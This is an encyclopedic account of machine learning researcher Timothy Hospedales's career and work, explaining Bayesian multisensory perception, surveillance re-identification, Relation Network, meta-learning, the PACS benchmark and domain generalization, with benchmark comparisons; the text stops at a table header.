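# Timothy Hospedales: career and research in machine learning

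## Who is Timothy Hospedales, and how did his career develop?

Timothy Hospedales is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data instead of following rules written in advance. He is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, where he leads the Machine Intelligence Group. He also runs Samsung's AI research centre in Cambridge, and his full Samsung title on his homepage is "VP AI, Head of Samsung AI Research Europe". His best-known work includes Relation Network, a method for recognising new kinds of object from a few pictures; PACS, a set of images in four styles for testing how well models perform on an unfamiliar style; and a survey of meta-learning, which uses experience of many learning problems to improve the learning algorithm itself. The computer science bibliography dblp lists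 184 conference papers and 44 journal articles under his name, nearly all written with students or colleagues.

Most of this work uses neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them. To train one, researchers feed it examples, called training data, measure how wrong its outputs are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They hold back other examples, the test data, to score the finished network, because a network can do very well on examples it has memorised and badly on everything else. Partway along the chain, the network has turned its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a well-trained network, similar inputs have similar embeddings. Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so people often fine-tune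 one that already works, which means training it a little further on their own data.

This all works best with plenty of training data that resemble the data the network will process in use. Often the available data are neither plentiful nor similar enough. For example, a camera may have recorded a certain crime only once, and a model that works on one building's cameras may fail on the next building's. Most of Hospedales's work since his doctorate addresses how to learn well from scarce or mismatched data.

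### Cambridge, Edinburgh and the lost dog

Hospedales took his BA in computer science at Cambridge in 2002. The physicist David MacKay advised his dissertation, on a probabilistic approach to eye-tracking with off-the-shelf equipment. According to the CV on his University of Edinburgh pages, the dissertation won the Computer Laboratory's prize for best dissertation, and he received a UK award for computer science student of the year. He then moved to Edinburgh, where he turned to neuroscience. His first MSc (2003) dealt with learning in single neurons, and his second (2004) with the reflex that keeps the gaze steady while the head moves. In 2008 he completed a PhD in neuroinformatics, which combines neuroscience and computing, under the roboticist Sethu Vijayakumar. One of his examiners, Amos Storkey, later co-wrote the meta-learning survey.

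In the thesis, *Bayesian Multisensory Perception* (2008), Hospedales asked how an observer, human or machine, should combine what it sees with what it hears. The easy case is the one where both signals certainly come from the same thing. Suppose sight puts an object at position $x_1$ and hearing puts it at $x_2$. Each sense has a precision, $p_1$ or $p_2$, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a reliable sense has a high precision. If the observer's prior guess is zero, with precision $p_0$, the best estimate of the position is

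$$\hat{y} = \frac{p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2}{p_0 + p_1 + p_2}$$

Averaging signals from different senses, giving more weight to the more reliable one, goes wrong when the signals have different causes. Hospedales gives the example of an owner looking for a dog that has run off in a forest. The owner sees leaves stir in one place and hears a bark from another. The bark may come from a different dog, so an owner who averages the two locations may walk to a spot where there is no animal.

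His answer was to have the observer choose between two models, one in which a single source produced both signals and one in which each signal had its own source. The observer calculates how probable the signals are under each model, allowing for every place the sources might be. If the signals nearly agree, they are more probable under the single-source model and the observer combines them, but if they are far apart, it keeps them separate. Hospedales built this reasoning into a computer with a camera and two microphones. The system learned what its users looked like without labelled recordings, kept track of them when something blocked the view, and worked out who said what in a conversation.

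The other half of the thesis applied the same idea to people. Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009), in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, modeled an earlier experiment by Hillis and colleagues, in which people looked at and touched three bars and picked the odd one out. If the brain always merged sight and touch into one height, people would miss a bar that looked too tall and felt too short by compensating amounts, however extreme the conflict. People did miss such bars, but only within a limited range of conflict. A model that also infers whether sight and touch belong together reproduces that range. Hospedales and Vijayakumar ran no new experiment, and a good fit to older data doesn't show whether the brain does this calculation or something similar. Hospedales was cautious in the thesis, writing only that the work might "begin to suggest" an answer.

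### Queen Mary and the surveillance cameras

In 2008 Hospedales moved to Queen Mary University of London as a postdoctoral researcher on SAMURAI, a European Union project on automated surveillance under the computer vision professor Shaogang Gong. The project ran from June 2008 to November 2011 with eight partners, according to the Estonian research agency ETAG, and its test site was an airport terminal. At the start, the university said the system should detect things such as unattended luggage or a car driven into the concourse and abandoned.

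Existing systems looked for such things with fixed rules and raised too many false alarms, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Hospedales worked instead on learning from the video what normal looks like. With Gong and Tao Xiang, Hospedales (2009) described the method in *A Markov Clustering Topic Model for Mining Behaviour in Video*. Topic models were developed for text analysis, where they sort words into themes, but this one uses small visual events in place of words. It groups events that tend to occur together into activities, groups activities into behaviours of the whole scene, and estimates how one behaviour follows another. Nobody has to label the video, and anything that fits the learned pattern badly counts as an anomaly. The team tested the model on three crowded public scenes, where it detected anomalies better than two standard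 models. According to the final report, such comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody can list in advance the real anomalies that a system will face.

The project developed a second topic model for behaviour that is known in advance but rarely filmed. In this model, ordinary and rare behaviour share part of their structure, so the few rare clips need to account only for what is different about them. The model could learn a behaviour from as few as one example, even when the operator did not mark where in the picture it happened. The project also worked on active learning, in which the program selects only the moments whose classification is most uncertain, or that look new, for a person to label. Both methods reduced the number of labels needed, some years before Hospedales's papers on few-shot learning with neural networks.

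SAMURAI also worked on re-identification, which means recognising the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap, usually without a usable image of the face. Other members of the project led most of that work, but Hospedales took the subject up with Gong and the doctoral student Ryan Layne. Earlier methods compared low-level features such as colour and texture. Layne, Hospedales and Gong pointed out in *Attributes-based Re-Identification* that most clothes people wear in public do little to tell them apart. In *Person Re-identification by Attributes* (2012), Layne and colleagues added traits that people could describe in words, and their model learned which traits to use and how to weight them. These traits complemented the low-level features on standard test sets. Layne and colleagues proposed in *Towards Person Identification and Re-identification with Attributes* that an operator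 could also use them to search from a verbal description when no picture of the person existed.

Layne and colleagues reported in *Re-id: Hunting Attributes in the Wild* (2014) that attribute detectors suited to one set of cameras did not carry over to another, so someone had to annotate every person in a large collection of images by hand for each new site. They instead discovered attributes automatically from a much larger and more varied set of examples, which removed the annotation for each site and improved re-identification on several datasets. The problem they addressed is an example of domain shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Domain shift became one of the two main subjects of Hospedales's later career.

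Hospedales became a lecturer at Queen Mary in 2012 and later a senior lecturer, and he founded the university's Applied Machine Learning Lab. From 2009 to 2016 he also consulted for Vision Semantics, a British company, on re-identification, sharpening low-resolution images and profiling behaviour in video from wearable cameras.

### Back to Edinburgh, and Samsung

He returned to Edinburgh in 2016 as Reader, a senior rank just below professor, and became a full professor in August 2020. His group now works on applications in computer vision, robot control, language, finance and medicine. Some of its funding comes from defence. The University of Edinburgh lists him as principal investigator on a project for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government agency, from January 2024 to June 2027.

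Samsung opened its British AI centre, in Cambridge, in May 2018, and Hospedales joined it in 2019 as a principal scientist. He was its head by 2023, but the exact date of his appointment is not on record, nor is the start of his wider European role. His CV lists only the 2019 post, and his homepage gives his current titles without dates. He also directs the centre's programme on machine learning and data intelligence.

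Samsung Research says the common theme of the Cambridge centre's work is algorithmic efficiency, which means building models that can compete with the best but are light enough to run, "and even continue to learn", on a phone. Two recent papers on language models show what this involves. Hospedales co-authored both but was not the first author of either.

The first is *FedP²EFT*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Kim and colleagues that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Its setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while their data stay where they are. A server sends the model out, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. A shared model serves some languages badly, so each device then fine-tunes it. The usual cheap method, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a small correction:

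$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. Their rank $r$ sets how much the layer can change. Engineers normally fix the rank by hand for every layer and every user, though a model trained mostly on English may need more adjustment for German than for English. A single device has too little data to determine which layers need more adjustment.

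Lee and colleagues therefore had the devices learn this choice together. A small neural network takes summary statistics of how a device's text passes through each layer and scores every unit of rank in every layer. During training, each device improves the scores by fine-tuning on its own data, then adjusts the small network to predict the improved scores. The server averages these networks across devices. A new device only has to run the averaged network, keep the highest-scoring ranks that fit its memory budget, and fine-tune.

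They tested this on news classification in 16 languages across 320 simulated devices. On devices not used in training, with the tightest budget, the method reached 58.3% accuracy in Tigrinya, compared with 41.9% for ordinary LoRA. The same scoring idea reached only 42.7% when each device worked alone, so nearly all the gain came from pooling experience across devices. The advantage narrows when more memory is available. At the largest budget, the method did best in 12 of the 16 languages, down from 15, and in English it fell behind LoRA, at 88.3% against 90.9%. In a separate test on text generation, it did poorly in Russian, which none of the training devices had used.

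The other paper concerns speed. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Expert Sharing*, studied language models that write a block of words, or pieces of words, at once instead of one at a time. (Hao Mark Chen, of Imperial College London, did the work as an intern at the Cambridge centre.) Many such models use a "mixture of experts": each layer holds dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. This saves arithmetic, but the chip must still fetch every chosen expert's weights from memory. For a block of $N$ words with $K$ experts each, the time a layer takes is roughly

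$$b \cdot U + a \cdot N K$$

where $U$ is the number of different experts that the whole block needs, $b$ the cost of fetching one and $a$ the cost of applying one to a word. Fetching dominates. As the block grows, its words call on more and more different experts, and much of the benefit of writing in parallel disappears.

The remedy is to choose experts for the whole block. The method adds up the router's weights over all the words, keeps the experts with the highest totals, and routes each word only to those. Chen and colleagues proved that the resulting error in a layer's output for any word is at most $2B\varepsilon$, where $B$ is the maximum size of an expert's output and $\varepsilon$ is the share of that word's routing weight that belonged to discarded experts. For a given number of experts, keeping those with the highest totals minimizes the sum of these bounds.

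On a model with 16 billion weights, the method cut the average number of different experts loaded per layer from 84 to 38 and kept 99.5% of the model's original accuracy on four sets of coding and mathematics problems. Older methods, which skip experts word by word, still loaded about 65 and kept less than half the accuracy. On a smaller model, however, one of the older methods kept 96.4%, so the gap between the approaches depends a good deal on the model. The expert layers ran up to 38% faster, but the whole computation ran only 8 to 14% faster, because the method doesn't speed up the other parts of the network. The tests ran on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, so they don't show whether a phone would gain as much.

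### Honours and editorial work

Hospedales became a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, in November 2021. The engineering association IEEE made him a Fellow in its class of 2025 "for contributions to data-efficient machine learning and meta-learning" (IEEE Computer Society, 2024). IEEE selected 338 of 1,058 nominees for that class.

A paper from his group that combined meta-learning with active learning won the best-paper prize at a 2018 workshop on automated machine learning. Another, which he wrote with Linus Ericsson and Da Li, won best paper at the 2023 AutoML conference. His student Kunkun Pang won the best student paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Pattern Recognition. Hospedales has been an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in computer vision, since 2019. He was programme co-chair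 of the British Machine Vision Conference in 2018 and associate programme co-chair of AAAI in 2022.

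## How did he and his colleagues get machines to learn from few examples?

In Hospedales's work, data-efficient learning and meta-learning overlap mostly in few-shot learning, the task of recognising new classes from a few labelled examples of each. A child can recognise a zebra after seeing one picture of another, but a neural network trained from scratch on one picture will mostly memorise it, because one picture gives very little information for setting millions of weights. The network needs knowledge from earlier problems, and researchers disagree about how best to supply it.

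### Learning to learn

In April 2020 Hospedales posted *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey of one approach, meta-learning, with Antreas Antoniou, Paul Micaelli and Amos Storkey of Edinburgh. They define meta-learning as improving a learning algorithm over many attempts at learning, whereas ordinary machine learning improves a model's predictions over many pieces of data. Taken loosely, that definition would include trying out settings at random and keeping the best, so they restrict the modern neural-network kind to methods that state an explicit goal for the learning algorithm and optimise the algorithm directly towards it.

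They write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{meta}\left(\theta^{*(i)}(\omega),\, \omega,\, \mathcal{D}^{val\,(i)}\right)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^{*(i)}(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{task}\left(\theta,\, \omega,\, \mathcal{D}^{train\,(i)}\right)$$

The lower line is easier to start with. There are $M$ practice tasks, numbered by $i$. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\omega$ for the way of learning, which might be the weights a model starts from or the size of the steps it takes. The model learns task $i$ from the set of examples $\mathcal{D}^{train\,(i)}$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}^{task}$ measures its error on them. "Arg min" means the value that makes what follows as small as possible, so $\theta^{*(i)}(\omega)$ stands for the model's weights after it learns task $i$ in the way $\omega$.

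The upper line defines $\omega^*$ as the way of learning, $\omega$, with the lowest total loss over all the tasks. The loss for each task, $\mathcal{L}^{meta}$, measures how badly the trained model does on $\mathcal{D}^{val\,(i)}$, a set of examples from the same task that the model did not train on.

Earlier authors had sorted meta-learning methods into three groups. Optimisation-based methods fit a model to each task step by step. In model-based methods, a network takes in a task's whole training set and produces a classifier, or its predictions, in a single pass. Metric-based methods compare a new input with the labelled examples and give it the label of the best match. Hospedales and his co-authors thought this grouping left out too much, and instead classified methods by three independent choices: what to learn ($\omega$), how to optimise it, and for what goal. For instance, $\omega$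 could be a loss function, found by gradient descent or, where the goal has no usable gradient, by an evolutionary algorithm.

MAML, a famous method from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, shows how this works. It looks for starting weights $\theta_0$ from which a model can learn any of a family of tasks in a few steps. For each practice task it takes a trial step,

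$$\theta_i = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_0)$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$, the gradient, is the direction in which the task's loss rises fastest and $\alpha$ is the step size. It then tests each adapted model $\theta_i$ on fresh examples and moves the starting weights so that the adapted models would have done better:

$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 - \beta \nabla_{\theta_0} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)$$

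with $\beta$ a second step size. On the three axes, MAML learns starting weights, optimises them by gradient descent, and aims at good performance on new tasks after a few steps on a few examples. The older grouping would only call it optimisation-based.

The survey also describes weaknesses. A single starting point may not suit very different tasks. A learning method can also overfit to its practice tasks, much as a model can overfit to its training data, and then fail on new tasks. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and consider it fairly common, especially when there are few practice tasks.

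### Relation Network

Hospedales's best-known few-shot method is Relation Network, a metric-based method that Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning to Compare*. The paper was published at the CVPR conference in 2018, with Flood Sung as first author and Hospedales as last. Relation Network learns to judge whether two pictures show the same kind of thing, and its weights then stay fixed for new tasks, whereas MAML adjusts a model's weights for each one.

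The network trains on episodes, small practice problems that imitate the few-shot problem it will be tested on. For each episode, the program picks classes at random from the training data, say five, and takes one labelled image of each. It then takes more images of the same classes as queries, which the network must match to the right class. The classes in the final test never appear in training, so remembering particular classes doesn't help.

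Within an episode, the embedding module, a small image network, turns every image into a feature map, an embedding that keeps the picture's rough layout and has 64 numbers at each position. The program then stacks the query's map on the map of a labelled example, which gives 128 numbers at each position. A second small network, the relation module, scores how well the two match on a scale from 0 to 1. The program does this for each of the five classes and picks the class with the highest score. If there are several examples per class, it adds their feature maps together before stacking, so each class still gets one score.

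Training pushes the score towards 1 for the right class and towards 0 for the others, using the squared error as the loss. Suppose the five scores for a query are 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.30, and class two is correct. The loss is

$$0.10^2 + (0.80-1)^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.1825$$

The network has already chosen the right class, but the loss is not zero. Almost half of it comes from the 0.30 score for class five, so training pushes hardest on that score. Both modules learn together from this loss.

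Its closest rival came from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Their method averages the embeddings of each class's examples into a "prototype" and assigns a query to the class whose prototype is nearest in straight-line distance. The method learns the embedding but uses a fixed comparison. Sung and colleagues argued that a fixed distance relies too heavily on the embedding being good, and they built an artificial example in which the learned comparison worked and several fixed or simpler ones failed. Snell and colleagues had instead guessed that the embedding network could learn all the complexity the task needed.

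The main test was miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, 20 of which are kept for testing. Each test problem has five classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. With one example per class, Relation Network scored 50.44% and Prototypical Networks 49.42%, a difference within the margin of error. With five examples per class, Relation Network scored lower, at 65.32% compared with 68.20%.

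Sung and colleagues objected that the two methods had trained on unequal episodes. Relation Network had trained with five classes per episode, while Snell and colleagues had trained Prototypical Networks with 30 for the one-example test and 20 for the five-example test, which makes training harder and improves the result. When trained with five classes per episode, Prototypical Networks scored only 46.14% with one example. The objection is fair, but it helps Relation Network only in the one-example case. Snell and colleagues' appendix gives 65.77% for five examples under five-class training, about level with Relation Network. Anyone using Prototypical Networks can also train on larger episodes.

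Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, was easier. Given one example of each character, Relation Network reached 99.6% accuracy when choosing among five characters, against 98.8% for Prototypical Networks, and 97.6% against 96.0% when choosing among 20. Scores this high left little room to distinguish between good methods.

The same design also does zero-shot learning, in which the network gets a description of each class instead of example images. A second embedding module processes the description, and the relation module compares the result with the picture. For CUB, a set of bird photographs, the description is a list of 312 attributes such as colour and feather pattern, similar to the traits Hospedales had used to recognise people across cameras. Relation Network chose the correct species 62.0% of the time from 50 that were not in its training episodes. The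 best earlier method in the comparison scored 61.4%, and Prototypical Networks, which used an older image network, scored 54.6%.

The 62.0% may overstate how well the method handled new classes, because the image network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that included some of the "unseen" classes in the usual test split. Sung and colleagues also ran a stricter split without this overlap and scored 55.6%, level with the best earlier method, though the measure and the image network also differed from the first test. When the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar species, which is closer to real use, Relation Network recognised 38.1% of the unfamiliar birds, compared with 23.8% for the next best method in the comparison.

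### The challenge from simple baselines

Two years later, researchers outside the group asked whether few-shot learning needed episodes. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared Relation Network, MAML and other methods with a simple baseline. They trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to the few examples of the new classes. Earlier papers had made this baseline look worse than it was by leaving out random crops, flips and colour changes during training. When Chen and colleagues added these, the baseline's five-example score on miniImageNet rose from 54.50% to 62.53%.

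They then gave all the methods the same image networks and five-class episodes, with these results (accuracy in percent on five-way problems):

| Method | Small network, one example | Small network, five examples | Larger network, five examples | Larger network, tested on birds, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, new final layer | 42.11 | 62.53 | 74.27 | 65.57 |
| Relation Network | 49.31 | 66.60 | 69.83 | 57.71 |
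| Prototypical Networks | 44.42 | 64.24 | 73.68 | 62.02 |
| MAML | 46.47 | 62.71 | 65.72 | 51.34 |

With the small network then in common use, Relation Network performs best, and it still leads Prototypical Networks in the one-example test when both use equal episodes. With a larger network, it falls behind both Prototypical Networks and the plain baseline. This fits Snell and colleagues' guess that once the embedding is good, a learned comparison adds little and may even hurt. But when training and testing both use birds, Relation Network stays slightly ahead of the baseline even with the larger network, at 84.05% against 82.85%.

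The last column shows results for methods trained on the general photographs of miniImageNet and then tested on telling bird species apart. The baseline beat all the meta-learners. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the meta-learners having trained only on episodes from one dataset, while the baseline fits a new classifier to the examples in each new task. When they let the meta-learners adapt further to the new examples, MAML improved a great deal and Relation Network less so. This looks like the meta-overfitting that the survey described a year later.

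Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) went further the same year in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*. They fine-tuned an ordinary network on both the labelled examples and the unlabelled test images, and beat the best specialised methods on four standard datasets. They took the result mainly as a sign that the tests were too limited, and did not recommend their approach as the solution to few-shot learning.

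Hospedales's own group at Samsung largely favoured simple methods. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) took a modern image network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, trained it further on episodes with Prototypical Networks, and, where the new task looked unfamiliar, fine-tuned it on the few examples. On miniImageNet this gave 95.3% accuracy with one example and 98.4% with five, about 45 and 33 points above Relation Network's original scores.

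Nearly all of the gain came from the first step. With five examples, a smaller version of the network scored 49.1% when it trained only on episodes, 97.0% with only the earlier training, and 98.0% with both. Episodes helped more on CIFAR-FS, a set of tiny images, where they raised the one-example score from 59.1% to 81.1%. Two meta-learners that were more elaborate than Prototypical Networks had beaten it on older networks, but they did worse than it on the new one.

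The classes in miniImageNet come from ImageNet, and the network had already trained on ImageNet pictures, including some from the test classes, though without their labels. Hu and colleagues admit that this breaks the definition of few-shot learning from a meta-learning point of view. They argue that the overlap does no harm in practice, because users care about building a classifier quickly from a few labels. They also point out that a network trained on a different collection of captioned photographs did about as well (98.1%). Exposure to the test pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the scores, although the other collection probably contained many of the same kinds of object.

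The method did much less well on images unlike everyday photographs. On chest X-rays with five classes, it scored 27.3% with five examples of each class and only 41.4% with 50, where guessing gives 20%. Relation Network had scored 23.0% and 28.5% in the same two tests. Hu and colleagues advised practitioners that a larger collection of training images and a modern network would probably help more than keeping up with the latest few-shot algorithms. Because the group had spent years designing such algorithms, its advice is fairly strong evidence that the critics were at least partly right.

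### Examples in the prompt

Large language models can now often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *VL-ICL Bench*, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) studied how well this works when the examples include images. They found that the usual tests, describing an image or answering questions about it, were poor measures of this ability. Models did slightly better with examples, but mostly because they learned the expected style of answer. When another language model judged the answers by meaning instead of exact wording, the benefit of examples almost disappeared.

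Zong and colleagues assembled ten tasks that a model can do well only by learning from the prompt. In one, the examples give made-up names such as "dax" to kinds of object, and the model must name the object in a new picture. In another, it must work out from examples that a question mark between two numbers means "plus". In a third, it must judge whether two images belong to the same class, which is what Relation Network was built to do.

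With no examples, every model scored zero on the made-up names. With examples, the best open model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, reached 98.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V reached 78.0%. GPT-4V went from 24% to 92% on the arithmetic task. Matching images was harder. LLaVA-OneVision scored 70.3% and GPT-4V 58.2% on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%. More examples sometimes lowered scores. One model read highlighted text in a picture correctly 24.7% of the time without examples and never did better with them. Pictures take up a lot of room in a prompt, and this model had trained on one picture at a time. Lengthening the prompt a model could handle helped only in some cases, but replacing the pictures with written descriptions made learning from examples much more reliable. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

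A remaining difficulty is knowing whether a model that has learned from very little data can be trusted. Someone with 100 labelled medical images can hardly spare enough of them for a reliable test. Mathematical guarantees exist, but for large networks they are usually empty, such as a promise that the error will be below 200%. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, found a way round this for one family of methods. Model merging takes several already trained models of the same design, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and mixes them:

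$$\theta_m = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \dots + \alpha_k\theta_k$$

Only the mixing proportions $\alpha$ have to be learned from the new examples. There may be a handful of them even when each model has billions of weights, which leaves little room for overfitting. An existing theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(Q) \le \hat{L}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

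Here $L$ is the error rate on new data and $\hat{L}$ is the error rate on the $n$ examples. $P$ is a distribution over possible mixing proportions, fixed in advance and centred on equal shares, and $Q$ is a distribution centred on the learned proportions. KL measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. Fine-tuning billions of weights can make KL enormous, but it can stay small when only a few proportions are learned, however large the models are.

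Even so, 100 examples can give only a limited guarantee. At 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.20 even if KL is zero, so a model with 10% error on its examples would at best be guaranteed an error of no more than about 30%. Kim and colleagues also use a tighter formula that helps when the model makes few mistakes on its examples. With no mistakes and KL at zero, it would guarantee an error of at most about 7%.

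They obtained meaningful guarantees from as few as 100 examples, both with an image model and with Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Some existing merging methods needed almost no change, while others had to optimise the guarantee itself during training. The theorem covers a model that draws slightly different proportions from $Q$ for every prediction, rather than one fixed model. Merging also requires suitable models to start from. The guarantee holds only for new data from the same source as the examples, so it would no longer apply if, for example, a hospital replaced its scanner.

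## What is PACS, and what did it show about models facing unfamiliar kinds of image?

PACS is named after the four styles of image it contains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Researchers call such a style or source of data a domain. Layne, Hospedales and Gong had already encountered domain shift, where the domain changes between training and use, in their work with surveillance cameras.

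Domain adaptation handles the shift by adjusting the model using some data from the new domain, often unlabelled. In domain generalization, the model trains on several domains and must then work on a domain absent from its training data, with no further training. The classes usually stay the same, but the model doesn't get even the few examples that few-shot learning allows. Domain generalization is useful when nobody has collected data from the new domain, or when little of it exists.

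### From sketches to PACS

PACS grew out of research on freehand sketches at Queen Mary. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015), with Hospedales as last author, described a network designed for such drawings. In a photo, texture can distinguish an eye from a button, but a sketch has only lines, so the first layer of Sketch-a-Net processed larger patches of the picture than photo networks did. The full system also used the order in which people drew the strokes and combined five networks trained on images blurred to different degrees.

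On 20,000 sketches of 250 kinds of everyday object, Sketch-a-Net reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for people in an earlier study. A single network without the stroke order scored 72.2%, so the lead over people came from the additions to that network, mainly combining five networks. The comparison favoured the network, which had trained on two thirds of the same collection, while some of the people had never seen a sketch of certain categories, as *Sketch-Specific Data Augmentation for Freehand Sketch Recognition* (2019) points out. People recognised only 2.5% of the seagull sketches, mostly mistaking them for other birds, while the network recognised 23.9%.

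AlexNet, a standard photo network of the time, did worse than Sketch-a-Net. It scored 67.1% using features learned from photos and 68.6% after Yu and colleagues retrained it on the sketches. A model that is good at photos may therefore be a poor starting point for drawings, and PACS measures this kind of gap.

Da Li, Yongxin Yang, Yi-Zhe Song and Hospedales introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). They argued that existing benchmarks were too easy. VLCS, one of the most popular, consists only of photographs, from four collections whose makers chose and framed their pictures differently, and deep networks could already handle much of that difference. They also thought such benchmarks were poorly motivated, because people can usually collect more photos, whereas there may never be enough examples of a particular style of art.

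PACS has 9,991 images in four styles and seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Some of the sketches come from the collection used for Sketch-a-Net. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with each style in turn and average the results. To measure the shift between domains, Li and colleagues compared models trained on the test domain itself with models trained only on the others. Accuracy was lower for the second group, by an average of 20.2 points in PACS and 10.0 in VLCS.

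### Separating what the styles share

The same paper proposed a method for domain generalization. It extends an idea that Khosla and colleagues had applied to simple linear models in 2012. In each layer of the network, the weights for training domain $i$ are the sum of two parts,

$$W^{(i)} = W^{(0)} + \Delta^{(i)}$$

where $W^{(0)}$ is common to all domains and $\Delta^{(i)}$ is specific to one. The hope is that the specific parts absorb the peculiarities of each style and leave in $W^{(0)}$ whatever identifies a horse in any of them. For an unseen style, the program drops the specific parts and runs the common part alone.

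Storing a separate $\Delta^{(i)}$ for every domain makes the model larger with each one and more likely to overfit. Li and colleagues therefore stacked the common part and all the specific parts of a layer into one block of numbers, $\mathcal{W}$, and required it to have a compressed form, the Tucker factorisation. For a layer that connects every input to every output, this is

$$\mathcal{W} = \mathcal{G} \times_1 U_1 \times_2 U_2 \times_3 U_3$$

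Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a small block, and the three matrices $U$ expand it to full size along the input, output and domain directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. With three training domains and the common part, the full block holds 4 million numbers. If $\mathcal{G}$ measures 100 by 100 by 2, the compressed version needs only about 220,000. Compression also allows the amount shared between domains to vary by layer, depending on the data. In the trained network, the early layers were largely the same for every style, and the last ones differed most.

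On PACS the low-rank method averaged 69.21%, against 67.05% for ordinary training, which fits one model to the pooled images from all the training domains. On unseen sketches, the hardest case, it scored 57.51% and ordinary training 54.07%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on paintings. On VLCS the two were nearly equal, at 72.11% and 72.02%, and Li and colleagues thought the domain shift there was too small for the extra weights to be worthwhile.

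On VLCS, ordinary training beat every earlier specialised method in the comparison, the best of which scored 68.60%. Part of that lead came from adjusting the whole network, while the earlier methods used fixed features.

### Rehearsing the shift

The same four authors soon applied meta-learning to the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, presented a method called MLDG that rehearses domain shift during training. At each step it sets aside some of the training domains as a mock test. It takes a trial step that improves the model on the remaining domains, checks the result on the mock test, and adjusts the weights to do well on both. If $F$ is the loss on the remaining domains and $G$ the loss on the mock test, MLDG minimises

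$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\beta$ the importance of the mock test. The approximation on the right holds for small steps. Its last term rewards weights at which the two gradients point the same way, so that a change that helps with photos and cartoons also helps with sketches. The formula resembles MAML's, but MAML prepares a model to adapt to a few new examples, and MLDG prepares it to work with none.

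MLDG averaged 70.01% on PACS, a little above the low-rank method, and it adds no weights to the network. Without the trial step ($\alpha = 0$), it scored 67.93%, close to the 67.24% for ordinary training in that paper, so most of the gain came from that step. The method also works outside image recognition. In a simulated game of balancing a pole on a cart, controllers trained on six pole lengths and tested on three others scored 165 out of 200 with MLDG and 97 with ordinary training, although the results of ordinary training varied widely between runs.

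Yiying Li (not Da Li), Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, went further by learning part of the loss function. A second small network, the critic, takes the features that the main network extracts from a batch of images and returns a penalty. The program updates the main network once with the penalty and once without it, compares the two versions on a set-aside domain, and trains the critic so that its penalty improves performance on that domain. The paper also covers new domains that contain new classes, where the features must be good enough for a simple classifier to learn those classes from them. It reported better results than earlier methods in both settings.

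### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalization, often tested with different networks and different amounts of tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including PACS and VLCS. They tested every method with the same networks, the same random crops and colour changes to the training images, and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. They ran everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

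No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the datasets. On PACS, ordinary training scored 85.7%, MLDG 84.8%, and CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features match across domains, 86.0%. These differences are small relative to the margins of error. The improvement in ordinary training itself since 2017 was much larger, as the PACS results show (accuracy in percent, by the style kept for testing):

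| Method and network | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
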